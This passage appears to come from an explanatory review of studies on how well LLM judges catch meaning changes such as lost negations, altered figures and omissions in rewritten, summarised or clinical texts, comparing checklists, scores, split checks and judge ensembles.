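Most totals are below 80 because the judges sometimes returned no usable answer. Only three of the eight planned comparisons met Kaliutau's standards for complete answers and correct controls, but the missing answers could not have reversed the direction of any result.

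Each prompt also contained two controls: a version of the passage that differed only by a heading, and an explicit denial of the source. The judges rejected the denial in all 924 usable responses, so the weakness they showed in this test was with qualifiers rather than plain negation. But an explicit denial is easier to recognise than a single "not" missing from the middle of a rewritten passage, so the controls do not show that these judges would catch every lost negation.

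The precision changes are numerical errors, but Kaliutau gives no separate results for these 11 cases. The test also included no changes to the figures themselves, such as 15 percent in place of 1.5 percent.

### Noticing a change and approving it anyway

In one passage, the planted change turned "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" into "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this change when the change appeared alone, but approved the rewrite containing it, even though it described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". When given the checklist, DeepSeek rejected the same rewrite.

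DeepSeek had therefore detected the change but rated it too small to matter. To look for similar cases, Kaliutau checked whether the judges' reasons contained both the original word and its replacement. They did for 13 of Qwen's 27 false approvals in rewrites, 5 of GLM's 18, 8 of DeepSeek's 60 and none of Gemma's 61. These counts are only a rough sign of detection, since a reason can contain both words for another purpose, and a judge may detect a change without mentioning it.

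The checklist directed the judges' attention, but it also set a stricter standard, under which changed certainty made a candidate unacceptable "even if the overall topic and gist match". The basic prompt asked only whether the candidate preserved the meaning, which a model could reasonably take to mean the main message. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the list and how much from the stricter standard.

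A reviewer who did not know the judges' verdicts examined 24 of the rewrites and found a possible change of meaning, besides the planted one, in 20. The false approvals are therefore more worrying, because the judges often had more than one reason to reject the text. The checklist's success is also harder to interpret, since a judge could reject a rewrite because of another change and still miss the planted one.

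Kaliutau also did not test the checklist on sound paraphrases, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. When the heading was the only difference, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages with the checklist and 4 of 78 without it. The gap between these rates is small enough to be chance, but it is a reason to measure false alarms before using the checklist.

All four judges were relatively small or fast models, so stronger ones may do better. But even GPT 5.4's ratings of edited documents in DELEGATE-52 matched the measured damage only moderately.

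### Scores out of ten

A judge that gives a score instead of a verdict can detect an error and still rate the text too highly. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) tested this with 373 altered clauses from two Quebec statutes. The alterations included dropping a negation, replacing "must" with "may" and multiplying an amount by ten. A DeepSeek model rated each clause five times on a ten-point scale for how well it kept the legal meaning.

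The judge gave identical clauses an average score of 10.00, altered clauses 6.69 and unrelated clauses 1.06. The alterations therefore lowered the score by 37% of the difference between identical and unrelated clauses. That is far better than the 2% to 4% drop with BERTScore and the embedding models, but worse than the 67% drop with an entailment model that checked both directions. The judge scored about 14% of the altered clauses no lower than an exact copy.

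Baral attributes the high scores to the instructions, which told the judge to deduct one point for each error. By that rule, a clause with one reversal should score 9, even if the reversal gives it the opposite legal effect. In a comparison of prompts, removing the list of error types raised the loss from 42% to 69%.

This does not contradict the result of Kaliutau's checklist, because the two lists had different functions. A single changed claim was enough to reject the text under Kaliutau's, while each error counted for one point under Baral's. For a dose limit, a pass-or-fail question is safer than a score, because correct text elsewhere does not make up for the wrong dose.

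The average score also depended on the direction of the change. It was 4.72 when "must" was replaced with "may", but 8.02 when "may" was replaced with "must". Both replacements change the law, so the judge seems to have rated how serious each change was rather than whether the meaning stayed the same. As in Kaliutau's audit, the test included no faithful paraphrases, so a prompt that lowers the scores of altered clauses might also lower the scores of faithful ones.

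A checklist made little difference in another study from November 2026, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026). Six judges examined records of AI agents that look up patients' data and order medicines or tests. Each faulty record contained one planted error, and Ghafouri compared how often a judge flagged the faulty record with how often it flagged the correct version.

When asked a simple question about whether the agent had completed the task correctly and safely, the judges flagged faulty records 80 percentage points more often than correct ones if the error left the agent's final answer unchanged, and 69 points more often if it changed the answer. With a clinical safety checklist, the differences were 83 and 65 points. The checklist may have added so little because the simple question already set a fairly strict standard.

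### Are wrong figures easier to catch than reversals?

*LongNovel* is one of the few sources of detection rates for particular types of error. Its judges compared summaries of about 900 to 1,500 words with sections of novels that were 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. An error counted as found only if the judge's explanation identified the same problem as the correct answer. GPT-5.2-chat found 82.81% of the numerical errors, its best result for any type, but only 36.25% of the errors in the order of events.

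*LongNovel* also tests reversed statements, which it calls "logical inversion". In one example, a wife persuades her husband to give his sisters nothing, but the summary says she persuades him to provide for them generously. The paper shows the detection rates for such reversals only in a chart and does not discuss them, so there is no exact figure to compare with the 82.81%.

The judges also missed some figures that were correct in another context. In one novel, an emperor sends 70,000 soldiers to a distant war and leads 40,000 against a rebellion at home. One summary said he used 70,000 to suppress the rebellion. A DeepSeek V4 model gave this summary 5 out of 5 and found no hallucinations.

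The detection rate also has to be weighed against false alarms. GPT-5.2-chat rejected 20% of the sound summaries for the shortest texts and 30% for the longest. In one case, a different judge listed several errors in a sound summary, but some of its "corrections" were identical to the original wording. A person would have to read such explanations to find out nothing was wrong.

Ghafouri found that judges had the most difficulty detecting misreported clinical values, where the agent's reasoning or answer contradicted the patient's record. These errors are similar to numerical errors in a summary. The finding does not necessarily conflict with the high rate in *LongNovel*, because an error's relative difficulty depends on the other errors in the test. Ghafouri compared misreported values with errors such as choosing the wrong patient, while *LongNovel* compared wrong figures with errors that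 could require tracking events across several chapters.

Showing the judges the agent's reasoning lowered their detection rate for misreported values by 18 percentage points. The reasoning could contain the false value, which may have made that value seem better supported. When a judge checks a rewritten text, it is therefore probably safer not to show it the rewriting model's explanation of its changes, although nobody appears to have tested this.

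Nobody appears to have published the rates at which the strongest current models, used as judges, detect changed figures and lost negations. Several newer models have replaced GPT-5.2-chat, so the best current judges would probably score above its 82.81%.

### How two small judges form a rating

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, examined what happens inside two judges when a summary contains an error. The judges, Themis (about 8 billion parameters) and Prometheus (about 7 billion), had extra training in rating texts. GPT-4o inserted one error at a time into summaries of news articles, and the judges rated the correct and altered versions from 1 to 5.

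To find which parts of a model affected the rating, Vasava and Jiang copied internal values from its processing of the correct summary into its processing of the altered one. If copying the values from one part restored the original rating, that part had helped to lower it. Both models have 32 layers. Roughly the first half compare the texts and pass the result to the end of the prompt. The later layers turn the result into a rating, which becomes recognisable at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus.

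When a number had changed, the models made the comparison mainly at the changed token. For antonyms and negations, they showed less activity around the changed word, and more of the comparison seemed to happen from the end of the prompt. This suggests that the models process the two kinds of error differently, but not that either method is more reliable.

Both judges rated summaries lower when an antonym or negation reversed a statement than when a number was changed. Themis usually gave reversed statements a 2 and changed numbers a 3. Prometheus gave reversed statements a 1 and most other errors a 4.

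These ratings show how severely a judge marks down an error when it responds to one. They don't show how often it responds, because Vasava and Jiang excluded pairs whose rating hardly changed. Suppose a judge hardly changed its rating for 90 of 100 summaries that had lost a negation, and gave the other 10 a rating of 1. With the 90 excluded, the judge would appear to rate every summary with a lost negation 1.

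The filter kept a pair only if the error changed the average rating implied by the model's probabilities by at least 0.05 points. According to their appendix, roughly 50% to 70% of the pairs with errors in names, numbers, pronouns or negation passed. In the other 30% to 50%, the error had almost no effect on the rating.

A change of 0.05 is so small that even a pair that passed could receive the same whole-number rating for both versions. A user of these judges could therefore notice errors in far fewer pairs than passed. The range also combines four types of error, so it does not show whether the judges overlooked more changed numbers or more negation errors.

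### Splitting the check and combining the answers

A lost exception is especially hard to detect for a judge that looks for false statements in the rewritten text. If a simplified leaflet keeps "Do not give more than 5 mg in 24 hours" but drops "unless a doctor agrees", the remaining sentence contains no invented words or wrong figures, so the judge can find the error only by checking for omissions.

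*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. When the faulty note contained added or altered content, the judges scored it below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design. When it was missing a fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote did not solve the problem.

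The judge detected more omissions when it listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Checking each fact separately detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Doing everything in one prompt detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions. For a translation or an edit, a judge should therefore look for the source's facts in the rewrite and the rewrite's facts in the source, as with figures and entailment.

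Checking a text piece by piece can also cause more false alarms. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims, and the mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 64% of sound texts with 20 claims. In one version of the *LongNovel* test, a program split each summary into short segments and rejected the summary if any segment failed. With the longest texts, DeepSeek-v3 rejected 92% of sound summaries this way, compared with 2% when it judged each summary as a whole. GPT-5.2-chat made fewer mistakes on single segments, and its false-alarm rate rose only from 30% to 32%.

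Combining several judgements can catch more errors, but it can also raise more false alarms. Pawar and colleagues used two judgements made independently by GPT-4.1 to label errors in summaries of synthetic financial texts, and counted a summary as hallucinated if either judgement found an error. If each judgement missed 20% of errors and raised false alarms on 5% of sound summaries, and their mistakes were independent, the pair would miss 4% of errors but raise false alarms on nearly 10% of sound summaries. Two answers from the same model often share the same mistake, so the benefit is probably smaller.

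A model wrote these financial texts to provoke particular errors. Texts meant to provoke numerical errors (wrong numbers, percentages or dates) had to contain at least eight to ten figures, some of them close together, such as 3.2% and 3.7%. Texts meant to provoke "negation flips" (dropped or inverted negations) had to include two or three important negations in complex sentences, near affirmative statements on a related topic. GPT-4.1 then received the text, a list of its key facts and a summary, and had to identify each false claim and assign it to one of ten error types.

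Pawar and colleagues obtained labels for 171 summaries but report no results by error type and no comparison with human labels, so the study does not show how well GPT-4.1 recognised either kind of error. They used the labels to test detectors that never see the source. Some of these detectors compare repeated answers from the same model. In 99% of the hallucinated cases, all the repeated summaries counted as having the same meaning, so checking for disagreement did not reveal the hallucination. The program compared the summaries by their embeddings, which may have hidden differences in single figures. The model could also have repeated the same error each time.

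A majority vote avoids the extra false alarms that come from flagging a text whenever any one judge objects, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *LongNovel*, a vote among DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a balanced accuracy of 82% on the longest texts, compared with 83% for DeepSeek V4 Flash alone.

In Ghafouri's study, it was more successful to combine judges with a different type of checker, a rule-based program that had access to the full patient record and could, for example, compare a dose directly with the correct one. Together they detected 97% of the planted errors. But Ghafouri had selected the correct records partly because they passed a rule-based check, so the result is weak evidence about how many false alarms such a program would raise elsewhere. The program also relied on rules for a small set of clinical tasks, and most texts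 that people ask a model to rewrite have no such rules.
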